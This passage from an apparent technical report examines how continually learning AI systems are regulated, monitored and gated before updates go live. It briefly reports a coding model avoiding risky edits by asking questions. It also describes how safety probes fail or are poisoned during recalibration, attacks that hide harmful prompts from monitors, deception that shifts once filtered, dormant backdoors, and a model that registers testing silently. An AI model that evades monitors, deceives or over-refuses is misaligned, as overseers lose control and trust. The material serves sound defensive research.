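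Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose testing the learning process itself. Evaluators would put many copies of a system through long simulated histories with different users, pausing the learning at intervals to test each copy. They would then train a second model on these histories to predict how a deployed copy will change. If none of 300 independent histories ends badly, the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of similar histories would.

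Simulated copies of a model may not stay similar to the deployed one. Two copies might start out almost identical and drift far apart, as weather forecasts do, or the simulations might never enter a bad state that real users do reach. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, four of 24 text streams accounted for all the most severe damage. If one history in six goes wrong, a developer who simulates ten has a 16% chance of seeing no bad ones.

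### What the EU requires of systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. If someone later makes a "substantial modification", the system counts as new and needs another assessment. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) quotes the legal definition. It covers changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.

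The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the law's intent, learned changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. Article 43 contains the same exception and requires the provider to document these changes.

Suppose a retailer retrains its hiring system every year on the latest applications, and its assessment allows a difference in accuracy between men and women of up to two percentage points. A new version with a difference of 1.5 points would stay within the plan, but one with three would not. CERRE discusses a similar retailer that also starts using the system to choose employees for promotion and adds an analysis of applicants' videos. These changes would probably be substantial if the first assessment didn't anticipate them.

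This exception is hard to use if a provider must predict what a large model will learn. In a 2025 study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon. The exception is more practical if the provider can set limits on measured performance and check that each version stays within them. CERRE likewise expects learned changes to stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. But the provider must then test often enough to know when the system has crossed a limit, so the testing burden remains.

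The Act also covers feedback loops like those in the previous section. Suppose a hiring system favours graduates of certain universities, the company hires them, and their records become the next training data. *Article 15* (European Commission) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate this risk or reduce it "as far as possible", and to address any loops that remain. It sets no numerical target for that reduction. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in the article's rules on robustness and cybersecurity more generally.

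Most providers don't have to meet these duties yet. The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2028. *Article 96* requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which CERRE still described as forthcoming in June 2026.

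General-purpose chatbots and coding assistants mostly fall outside the high-risk rules. They have no single intended purpose, and no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. A company that turns a chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. CERRE finds the law less clear when recruiters ask an ordinary chatbot to summarise CVs.

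### American rules for medical devices and large models

In the United States, a company can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. The company can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. FDA guidance completed in December 2024 covers changes that software makes automatically. Under the guidance, the company should also state whether a change will reach every device or only particular hospitals or patients, which this report calls the scope of an update.

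Change plans declared in advance suit devices with a narrow task. Developers can test a program that looks for tumours in scans on the same set of confirmed cases after every update, but no comparable set covers everything people ask a chatbot. Even a good plan can miss effects on other systems. In CERRE's hospital example, the first system was retrained under such a plan, but the retraining could still have delayed alarms in the second.

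California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report on each new model of this size and on any "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law leaves companies much of the judgement about which modifications are substantial, but large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide. A company that updates a model every five hours might reasonably consider each update too small to report, even though a year of updates would produce a very different model.

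Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out a weakness in laws that rely on training compute, such as SB 53 and parts of the EU's AI Act. If models gain abilities from their users, the compute used before release becomes a poorer guide to what they can do. Copies of the same model might also come to differ greatly, so a regulator might have to examine individual copies, which would reduce their users' privacy somewhat.

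Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software firm adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change without intending it and probably couldn't have detected it. The developer could have run the right tests but no longer controlled what the model learned.

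### Limits on drift

The Oxford group proposes that a deployed model should stay within a set, measurable distance of the version evaluators tested, and that exceeding this distance should automatically trigger new tests. A regulator would have to decide which version to measure from, what to measure and how much change to allow.

Comparing each version only with the previous one would miss slow drift. Suppose each update lowers a model's score on some ability by 0.01 points. No update would exceed a limit of 0.05 points, but at Composer's pace the score would fall by 17.5 points in a year. If the limit were a two-point change from the last fully tested version, it would trigger new tests after about 200 updates, or six weeks.

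For general-purpose models, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues propose scoring several broad abilities before and after a change and adding up the differences. If four abilities each fall by one point, the total is four, the same as if one ability falls by four points. A rule based only on the largest difference would give one in the first case and four in the second. The researchers prefer the total because repeated changes in the same direction add up. They also concede that a model's tendencies, and hence its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same, so a model that had only stopped refusing harmful requests could have a total of zero.

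They also consider comparing the two versions' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the method subtracts the agreement expected by chance. In its simplest form, the score is

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

If both versions answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 65%. If they agree on 93% of questions, the score is 0.80, where 1 means identical answers. The score can reveal changes that leave overall accuracy the same, but only on the kinds of question in the test. The study sets no threshold for either measure and leaves that decision to policymakers.

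A limit on average distance also gives weak protection against rare failures. KL divergence, which Shenfeld and colleagues used to predict forgetting, shows how weak. Suppose the tested version fails at a rate *q* of 1 in 100,000, and the developer allows each new version a divergence *D* of at most 0.01 nats per answer from it. The new failure rate *p* must then satisfy

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le D$$

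This allows *p* to reach about 1 in 440, more than 200 times the original rate. To guarantee a rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to lower the limit to 0.00014 nats. These are worst cases, in which all the permitted change makes failures more likely, and most updates would do far less harm. But a developer who wants to rule out rare failures can't rely on a small average distance and has to test for those failures directly.

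The Oxford group also wants developers to keep detailed logs of what a model has learned, so that investigators can trace a change in behaviour. It suggests separating the parts of a model that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn, although it acknowledges that today's models have no such division. It proposes that test reports state how long their results should remain valid. A report might cover 30 days of use, or all versions within two points of the tested one, whichever ends first.

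Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues would let a system learn only while its behaviour remains predictable. If simulated histories reliably predicted its behaviour for 500 updates but not for 1,000, the developer would pause learning at 500 and rerun the full tests.

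## What must be monitored, and how quickly?

Between full tests, an operator has to find faults while people are using the model. Cursor's Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or about 16.7 million an hour. If every customer gets a faulty version and the engineers take two hours to notice and replace it, that version will have handled about 33 million requests.

Only some of its answers will be bad. The expected number is

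$$N = R \times s \times T \times f$$

where *R* is the number of requests per hour, *s* is the share of traffic that goes to the faulty version, *T* is the number of hours until its replacement, and *f* is how often it fails. For a fault that spoils one answer in 10,000, Tab's traffic would give:

| Share of traffic | Time until replacement | Requests handled | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 hours | 400 million | 40,000 |
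| 100% | 2 hours | 33 million | 3,333 |
| 5% | 2 hours | 1.7 million | 167 |
| 5% | 20 minutes | 278,000 | 28 |

A small release protects users less than the table suggests if the operator finds faults by counting bad answers. Suppose an automatic check catches a tenth of the bad answers, and an alarm goes off after ten catches. About 100 bad answers will have gone out by then, whether that takes four minutes at full traffic or 72 minutes at 5%. A small release helps more when the operator finds faults on a fixed schedule, such as through a nightly test or complaints that arrive the next day.

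A faulty model also stays in use during the repair. OpenAI's rollback to the old GPT-4o took about 24 hours. A new version doesn't necessarily remove the fault. Tab gets new weights about every two hours, but each version builds on the one before. If a monitor is slower than the update cycle, later versions will inherit the fault before anyone knows about it.

### Incoming feedback

An operator can check feedback for problems before training on it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose records for this purpose in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*. In one of their examples, a travel agent program learns from ratings which flight providers people prefer. An attacker's bots give the program five stars when it picks a scam provider and one star when it picks a legitimate one.

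To catch the bots, the operator would log how much authority each account has and how fast it submits ratings. Warning signs include ratings that arrive at fixed intervals and a fivefold jump in top ratings for one tool from a single region. But a company training its staff on a Monday morning could produce a similar burst, and a patient attacker could avoid creating one. Counting ratings also won't reveal an honest mistake that many users share.

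Zhang and colleagues also suggest checking whether less safe answers earn higher rewards, and whether users' satisfaction rises while the model's compliance with safety rules falls. These checks could expose a problem that involves no attacker, such as the praise Liu and colleagues found for answers to inappropriate requests. The checks depend on a separate safety score, so they miss any harm the score doesn't cover.

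### The weight change

For each update, Zhang and colleagues would record who submitted it, check that the training job used approved settings, and verify a cryptographic signature on the new weights, which shows whether anyone has altered the file since its owner signed it. These measures can expose an intruder who swaps the weights or starts an unauthorised training job, but not poisoned feedback that the company's own program used in the normal way, because the resulting weights would carry a valid signature. In a live system the submitter is usually a program, so a useful record would also list the feedback in each update and the accounts it came from.

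The paper also proposes scoring how unusual each weight change is. The simplest measure is the change's length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual weights. If recent updates had an average length of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02, an update of length 0.60 would be five standard deviations above average and worth investigating. An update can also be unusual even if its total length is normal. A length of 0.50 could come from changes of about 0.09 in each of 32 layers, or from a change of 0.50 in a single layer. An operator would therefore also have to score each layer separately.

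These scores could catch a corrupted training run or a crude attempt to plant a backdoor, but they don't show whether a change is good or bad. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the model whose weights moved farthest made the best predictions. An attacker could also spread a harmful change over many normal-sized updates. Zhang and colleagues argue for these measures in a position paper but don't test how many bad updates the measures would catch.

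### Internal activity

A monitor can also use the model's activations. The simplest kind is a probe, a small classifier that combines the activations into one score and flags a request if the score reaches a threshold. Google already uses such probes to protect some public versions of Gemini against misuse. But a probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model, and an update can change what those activations mean.

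Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested how much this matters. They trained probes on sets of 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. They studied 16 public updates to models of up to 9 billion weights and repeated two with a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 comparisons.

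False alarms at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, most of which involved updates that turned a base model, trained only to continue text, into an assistant. In the worst case, with Mistral-7B, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The other nine comparisons mostly involved updates to models that were already assistants. False alarms at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one, the update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2. The share of harmful prompts the probe caught also fell in that update, from 73.8% to 36.5%, so the drop in false alarms was a bad sign. The two groups also differed in how the models received their prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the gap.

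A common quality check would have missed all of this. It measures how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, and that figure never changed by more than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. To see how this can happen, suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones. The table shows the effect of moving every score by the same amount:

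| Change in every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% |
| Up by 1 | 9% | 95% |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% |

The order of the prompts is the same in all three rows. In real updates, the spread of the scores also changed, and these two changes together explained most of the change in false alarms.

Recalibration helped with the false alarms but didn't always restore detection. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and moved the threshold so that the probe again flagged 1% of them. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the false-alarm rate on other prompts to within about 4% of its target. For Mistral-7B, however, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% after recalibration in one dataset, and from 71.3% to 62.6% in the other. The nine comparisons did not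 include the update that had halved detection.

The stored prompts must also be protected from attackers. A threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 prompts flags ten. When the researchers added ten high-scoring harmful prompts, these became the ten flagged, which raised the threshold, and the recalibrated probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. A live system that recalibrates on whatever its users send would be easy to attack in this way.

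None of the updates came from live user feedback, and turning a base model into an assistant takes far more training than one live update. But Shire and Kim also trained adapters for Mistral-7B, and after only 25 steps on a safety dataset, the probe's false alarms reached 21 times their target at the worst-affected layer, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. Longer training did not make the problem worse. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the result suggests that a quick round of safety training meant to repair a live model could disable one of its monitors. Rerunning the stored prompts after every update is a precaution that takes little compute.

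In another experiment, an attacker who controlled the update tried a more targeted attack, hiding only one category of harmful prompt from the probe. For one of three categories, this worked in three of five attempts without triggering either check for a faulty probe. Testing the probe on a hidden set of labelled harmful prompts from each category exposed all three successful attacks. However, the researchers designed that test after seeing the attack, and no attacker had a chance to adapt to it.

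### How much can interpretability tools add?

A probe detects one property that its designer chose in advance. Newer tools try to describe a model's internal activity in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one model to turn activations into a description and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. Both models are rewarded for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had internally registered that it was being tested but had not mentioned this in its output. The method would be useful if a model like the imaginary CodeBot learned to recognise its testers.

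The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the description to be true. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings with other methods, but there may not be time for that when a new version of a system comes out every few hours. The describing model also learns from the activations of one particular model, so, like a probe, it could go out of date after an update.

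Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Many monitors read a model's answers and written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

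Even a reliable tool of this kind would miss some of the damage live updates can do. If users have taught a model a wrong drug dose, the model may produce it in the same way as a correct one, with no sign of deception or hidden intent in its activations.

### Outputs

The most direct check is to give every checkpoint the same test prompts. Since the prompts never change, a clear change in the answers must come from the model. A few hundred prompts can reveal within minutes that a model has stopped refusing an obvious request or has forgotten how to write working code. They are too few to measure rare failures, since measuring those may take about 30,000 trials per checkpoint. An average over fixed examples can also hide a narrow change, as it did in the perplexity detector that missed all 100 of Feng and colleagues' attacks. Fixed prompts cover only the problems somebody thought of, and before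 the GPT-4o release those did not include sycophancy.

Real requests cover more, but they vary from day to day. If Monday's users ask riskier questions than Sunday's, bad answers may increase even though the model hasn't changed. An operator can allow for this by also sending a sample of live requests to a frozen copy of the last fully tested version. Users see only the current model's answer, and an automatic check grades both answers. This takes extra computing, and it works for only one turn at a time, because the user's next message responds to the answer they saw.

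Checking the results all day makes false alarms more likely. A conventional test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator looks once. Composer gets about 33 new versions a week, and testing each of them once gives an 82% chance of at least one false alarm, even if every version is fine. Checking a single version repeatedly as its results accumulate also raises the risk, and an operator who never stopped checking would eventually get a false alarm.

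A sequential test lets the operator check constantly. It uses only the requests on which exactly one of the two copies fails. The score starts at 1. The operator multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version fails and by 0.5 whenever only the frozen copy fails, and raises the alarm if it reaches 20. If the two copies are equally good, the two results are equally likely, so the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 and the average score stays at 1. If more than one run in 20 ever reached 20, those runs alone would push the average above 1, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the operator checks.

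Suppose the frozen copy fails on one request in 1,000 and the new version on three. They then disagree on about four requests in 1,000, and the new version is at fault in three of those. After 20 disagreements, split 15 to 5, the score is

$$1.5^{15} \times 0.5^{5} \approx 13.7$$

After 24, split 18 to 6, it is 23.1 and the alarm goes off. By then the test has used about 6,000 requests.

The 5% limit applies to each version separately, so running a new test for each of Composer's 1,752 versions a year could produce 88 false alarms. Raising the alarm level to 1,000 cuts this to fewer than two a year on average, but the test then needs about 13,000 requests to detect the same fault. Collecting that many takes five minutes with 1% of Tab's traffic, but almost two weeks for a company with 1,000 requests a day.

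A large company usually has enough requests to detect a fault, so detection depends mainly on the automatic check, which can't count failures it doesn't recognise. A fault that affects only one language or one customer's adapter can also go unnoticed in the overall count, unless the operator tests that group separately and allows for the additional false alarms.

### Effects on users

Some harms, such as a hidden security hole or a quarrel made worse by flattering advice, appear only later. Operators can track whether users keep the model's code, whether customers keep returning for help with the same problem, or what users say in a survey a month later. Such measures can reveal harm from responses that users approved of at the time. They usually miss harm to people who don't use the product, such as the other person in the quarrel.

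Someone who works with Composer for four weeks may use as many as 134 versions, so it is hard to trace a gradual decline in the quality of their work to any one of them. One solution is to keep a randomly chosen 1% of users on the last fully tested version for a month and compare them with everyone else. The difference shows the combined effect of that month's updates, but not which update caused it. Users in the comparison group also have to wait for any improvements.

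### When the monitor becomes part of the training

Developers will want to train the model to stop giving the bad answers a monitor finds. Suppose 100 answers in every 10,000 are harmful and the monitor catches 90. If training penalises every flagged answer, those 90 may disappear, which is a large improvement. But the monitor then catches nothing, and its alarm count will stay at zero even if training on user approval increases the ten harmful answers it missed to 50. The booking chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiments likewise switched to a different deception when a filter caught the first.

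*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that monitoring only a model's outputs may fail under this kind of pressure, and recommends monitoring its internal activity. Internal monitors can also fail if they influence training. Shire and Kim cite reinforcement learning experiments in which monitors that judged each token separately were easy to evade, while some that combined evidence from the whole text remained effective.

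A developer can keep one monitor's output out of the rewards, the training data and the choice of checkpoints. Its readings will remain informative for longer, provided engineers don't keep adjusting the reward until that monitor stops flagging problems.

People can also read a random sample of the answers that no monitor flagged. In the example above, about one in 1,000 of these answers is harmful after training, so they would have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one.

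## Can a harmful update be rejected before it is served?

Monitoring reveals a fault only after some users have received bad answers. An update gate tests the new weights first, while everyone is still using the old ones. It works in three steps:

1. Apply the proposed update to a copy of the current model. This copy is the candidate.
2. Compare the candidate with the current model on material that played no part in the update.
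3. Serve the candidate if it passes, discard it if it fails, or hold it until more evidence arrives or a person has reviewed it.

The test material must be independent of the text used for the update. Luo and colleagues found that an update can improve a model's predictions of that text while making its predictions of other text worse.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) specifies a strict gate for updates to a model of 4 billion weights that trains on problems it proposes itself. A candidate update must pass four checks, and any check not run counts as failed. It must beat the current model in a statistical test and lose no more than five percentage points of accuracy on any earlier release's test set. The gate also confirms which adapter the server has loaded and compares some of the server's answers with those from testing, in case an operator tests one file and serves another.

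### Feedback, weights or behaviour

A gate on the feedback is the cheapest kind, because it can stop an update before any training. Screening users' messages worked well against Feng and colleagues' attacks, but this kind of gate depends on correct labels. Luo and colleagues tested a gate that kept every update from human text and rejected every update from the model's own text. They compared it with a gate that ignored the source and tested the updated model, then mislabelled a growing share of the sources. These are the final losses on human text, where lower is better:

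| Sources mislabelled | Gate on the source label | Gate on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.807 | 3.820 |
| 21% | 3.838 | 3.829 |
| 39% | 3.858 | 3.822 |
| 100% | 4.254 | 3.824 |

With correct labels, the simpler gate did slightly better. The difference at 21% could be chance, but from 39% the behaviour gate clearly did better. Source labels don't help an agent that trains only on its own actions, because every update has the same label.

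A check on the weight change can block a corrupted file or an abnormally large step, but for the reasons given earlier, it is a poor way to judge whether an ordinary update is harmful.

Testing a model's behaviour comes closest to checking what the operator cares about, but the result depends on the measure. In *STABLE*, Hoy and Celik (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B a series of eight factual items through adapters. Their gate limits the damage each adapter may do. If an adapter exceeds the limit, the gate shrinks its weight changes until it complies, or rejects it if that would take too much shrinking. They measured damage in three ways: lost accuracy on earlier items, lost confidence, and KL divergence. The model drifted about equally far under all three, but learned most when the gate measured accuracy. The study reports the better of two evaluations for each gate, so small differences mean little.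 The confidence gate scores each model on the model's own answers, so a model that has become confidently wrong would pass.

### When is a gate worth having?

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, give a condition for updating through a gate to be better, on average, than never updating:

$$\pi\alpha G > (1-\pi)\beta L$$

Here π is the share of proposed updates that would help, *G* is their average gain, and *L* is the average loss from the others. The gate accepts a share α of the helpful updates and a share β of the harmful ones. The left side is the average gain per proposal, and the right side is the average loss.

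Suppose 60% of proposed updates would raise a model's score by one point and 40% would lower it by three. Accepting all of them would lower the score by 0.6 points per proposed update on average. A gate that accepts 70% of the helpful updates and 10% of the harmful ones would add 0.42 points and lose 0.12, for an average improvement of 0.30 points per proposed update.

Even a gate that satisfies the inequality can be worse than no gate. If 95% of the updates would help, accepting everything gains 0.80 points per proposal, while the same gate gains only 0.65 because it rejects many good updates. If one harmful update in a hundred causes a loss of 1,000 points, the average loss *L* rises to about 13. Accepting everything then gains 0.30 points per proposal and the gate gains 0.60, provided it rejects these disastrous updates as often as other harmful ones.

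The experiments by Cheng, Du and colleagues show the same trade-off. A coding agent repaired nine kinds of faulty program over 12 rounds and could save a new instruction after each round. These updates were notes and not weight changes, but the gate worked in the same way. The strict gate required an improvement on private tests that the agent never saw, while the loose one used only the tests the agent could see. Over 27 runs, with each instruction applied only to the kind of program it came from, the results were:

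| Gate | Updates accepted | Accepted updates that lowered the next score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0 | 0.764 |
| Strict | 63 | 0 | 0.862 |
| Loose | 287 | 11 | 0.953 |

The strict gate prevented every observed loss but gave up about half of the possible gain. But when each instruction applied to all nine kinds of program, the loose gate accepted 151 updates, 71 of which lowered the next score. The average score over the run was 0.744 with the loose gate, 0.785 with the strict gate and 0.793 with no updates. Even the strict gate accepted 12 updates, six of which did harm, because it had tested them only on the kinds of program seen so far. A loose gate may therefore be the better choice for updates served to one customer but a bad choice for updates served to everybody.

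### Why extra tests may add nothing

If a candidate update has to pass several tests, a harmful one gets through only when every test misses it. If three tests each miss 20% of harmful updates and their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If all three miss the same updates, together they still miss 20%.

Extra tests can also reject more helpful updates. If three independent tests each accept 90% of helpful updates, only about 73% will pass all three. Adding a redundant test may therefore block more helpful updates without catching any more harmful ones.

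In the coding experiment, 209 of 479 harmful or useless proposals passed the tests the agent could see. Only 12 passed a combination of private tests and checks on how the programs' outputs should relate to one another. All 12 also passed the visible tests, so requiring a pass on both did not reject any more of the bad proposals.

The GPT-4o release had a more serious version of this problem, since thumbs-up ratings counted in both the reward and the A/B test.

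### Settlement

Luo and colleagues built a gate called Settlement for models that train on their own text. It compares the losses of the current and updated models on a passage of human text, *q*:

$$A = L(q;W)-L(q;W+\delta)$$

*W* stands for the current weights, δ for the proposed change and *L* for the loss. Settlement accepts the update if *A* is zero or more, which means the update has not worsened the model's predictions of the passage. If no suitable passage is available, Settlement delays the update until one is.

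Settlement rejected nearly all updates from the models' own text. The table shows the loss added by the end of the stream, compared with discarding every such update:

| Model size | Updates accepted | Added loss without the gate | Added loss with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22 of 936 | 3.18 nats | 0.07 nats |
| 760 million | 18 of 312 | 1.26 nats | −0.02 nats |

A gate that rejected every update would have done about as well, so the team also tested Settlement on a stream of human text, where there was something to learn. It accepted 89 of 113 updates. Predictions improved by 0.053 nats, compared with 0.045 when the model kept every update, so the gate did not reduce learning on this stream.

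For agents, practice tasks replaced the human passage. In the simulated shop WebShop, Settlement accepted 10 of 180 batches of updates, and the agent completed 18.5% of tasks perfectly, compared with 16% without updates and 10.5% when every batch was applied. However, the practice and final tasks came from the same pool and may have overlapped.

In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the team tried two sizes of update. Settlement accepted 12 of 36 batches of the smaller updates and 7 of 36 batches of the larger ones. The agent then solved 91% of unfamiliar tasks with the smaller updates and 90% with the larger ones, compared with 87% without updates. No run fell below 88%, so settlement clearly prevented the collapse seen when the agent kept every update. It is less certain that the accepted updates improved the agent, because its success rate over all tasks was only one or two points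 higher than without updates.

### Safe alone, harmful together

Luo and colleagues also tested a group of pending updates separately, each against the same starting weights, and then applied every update that passed. All 113 updates from human text passed, but applying them together made the model's predictions 1.09 nats worse than applying none. Ordinary learning, in which each update starts from the weights left by the last, improved predictions by 0.03 nats.

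Updates that each pass the gate alone can do harm when applied together. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, which is 0, and its loss is (*w* − 1)². Five users report the same problem, and each report produces an update of +0.8. Any one of these updates lowers the loss from 1 to 0.04, so all five pass if the gate tests each against the original model. Applied together, they move *w* to 4, where the loss is 9. If the gate instead applies each accepted update before testing the next, it accepts the first but rejects the second, which would raise the loss from 0.04 to 0.36.

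Updates that could each be harmless alone can also cause harm together. One might teach a coding agent to delete temporary files without asking, and another might teach it to treat old backups as temporary files. With both updates, the agent deletes old backups without asking.

An operator can't test every combination of updates, since 20 updates can be combined in more than a million ways. The operator can instead test the exact weights that users will receive. Under the rule in *The Frontier Must Grow*, a candidate can replace the current model only if it was trained from that model. If another update has gone live in the meantime, the candidate's earlier test result no longer counts.

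Batching corrections greatly reduces the testing needed before updates are served. A developer can combine 1,000 corrections into one update and test it once, but a failure then delays the good corrections along with the bad. If a single correction caused the failure, the developer can find it by repeatedly halving the batch, retraining and testing again, which takes about ten rounds. Halving doesn't work if the harm comes from a combination of corrections that end up in different halves.

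### A region of allowed weights

A developer can work out in advance which weight values are safe, instead of testing each update. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a lower and an upper limit for every weight, so that any model whose weights all stay within their limits meets a stated requirement. After training, the program moves any weight that has crossed a limit back to that limit.

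The toy coding agent from earlier asks before deleting a backup with probability σ(*w*₁ + *w*₂), where both weights start at 1. If it must ask at least 80% of the time, *w*₁ + *w*₂ must be at least 1.386. One safe region keeps each weight at or above 0.693. The complaint about temporary files would have pushed *w*₁ down to −0.46, but the limit stops it at 0.693. The agent then asks before deleting 84% of backups and 67% of temporary files. The rate for temporary files was 73% before the complaint and would have fallen to 39% without the limit, so the user loses most of the improvement.

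The region also excludes good models. A model with weights −3 and 6 handles both kinds of file well and meets the requirement, but −3 is far below the limit for *w*₁. Because each weight has its own limit, the region can't allow one to fall only when the other rises.

For a real network, the program uses interval bound propagation. It starts with the range allowed for each weight and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values the network could produce, which gives a worst case for the model's answers. This calculation takes at most four times as long as running the model normally. The program then searches for the largest region of weights whose worst case is still acceptable. But the calculated ranges become too wide as they pass through the layers, so in a deep network the early layers may have almost no room to change.

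The guarantee holds for any training data and method, even if an attacker supplied all the feedback. It covers only the chosen requirement, and only on inputs like those in the test sample. The worst-case test result must also exceed the guaranteed level to allow for chance. With 1,000 examples that were not used to choose the region, guaranteeing 80% accuracy with 95% confidence requires a worst-case accuracy of about 84%.

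Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small image networks and on the final layer of a larger one, ResNet18. They also tested single-layer classifiers that detect hate speech or judge sentiment from a language model's frozen internal representation of a text. They did not test a model that generates text. In one image test, accuracy on a new task was 20% with the largest region the program found, and rose to 73% when the program used examples of the new task to decide which weights to leave free. The operator of a live system would therefore need some idea of what users will teach it.

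### Comparing each step with earlier refusals

*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence applied during training. It covers models whose maker has hidden a harmful behaviour that appears only after someone else trains the model on ordinary data. Such a model has to behave well at release to escape notice, so its early answers can serve as a reference.

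The Safety Buffer holds 50 examples, each consisting of a harmful request, the model's answer at release and a harmless version of the request. Before each training step, the program makes a temporary copy of the model, moves its weights roughly as the step would, and checks whether the old refusal has become less likely for the harmful request than at release, or more likely for the harmless one. Either change adds a penalty that adjusts the real step to counter it. For example, if the loss on the old refusal of a harmful request was 0.2 at release and would rise to 0.5, the penalty is proportional to the increase of 0.3. If the loss would fall to 0.1, there is no penalty. This is not a true gate, because the step always goes ahead in some form.

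After training on maths problems, a poisoned Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 61.5% of harmful requests without the defence and 1% with it. The defended model wrongly refused 2% of harmless requests. Simply adding the same examples to the training data also stopped the harmful answers, but raised wrongful refusals to 44%. After training on three tasks in a row, the rates of harmful answers were 73% without the defence and 1.5% with it. Each step took up to 17% longer than with the other defences tested.

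The reference answers are not always safe. A separate judge model rated 92% of them as safe for this language model, but only 78% for an agent that works from screenshots. When the researchers replaced half of the examples with harmful ones, the language model's rate of harmful answers rose only from 1% to 3%, but the screenshot agent's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 49%. The harmful requests come from public test sets, so newer or more specialised dangers may be missing. A check against fifty old refusals also doesn't test for wrong drug doses or whether the model has begun to flatter its users. The tests covered models of up to 8 billion parameters.

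### Composer's release test

Composer's release tests show that a commercial system can screen updates before serving them within a five-hour cycle. The tests, which include CursorBench, block a checkpoint only if its scores drop significantly. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many checkpoints have failed.

The tests evidently missed Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits, which the engineers noticed through monitoring. Perhaps the test tasks were clearly specified, which would give a model little reason to ask questions.

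A rule that rejects only updates with a statistically significant decline will accept an update whenever the test is inconclusive. Suppose a test has 500 tasks, the current model solves 70% of them, and a candidate is really two percentage points worse. If the two models' errors are independent, a conventional 5% test would miss the decline, and the candidate would pass, about 83% of the time. Requiring a significant improvement instead would stop nearly all such candidates, but would also reject about 83% of those that are really two points better. Giving both models the same tasks and counting only those on which they disagree makes the test more sensitive, and so does using more tasks. With small updates, however, the outcome will often still depend on whether the operator accepts or rejects inconclusive results.

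### Overfitting to the gate

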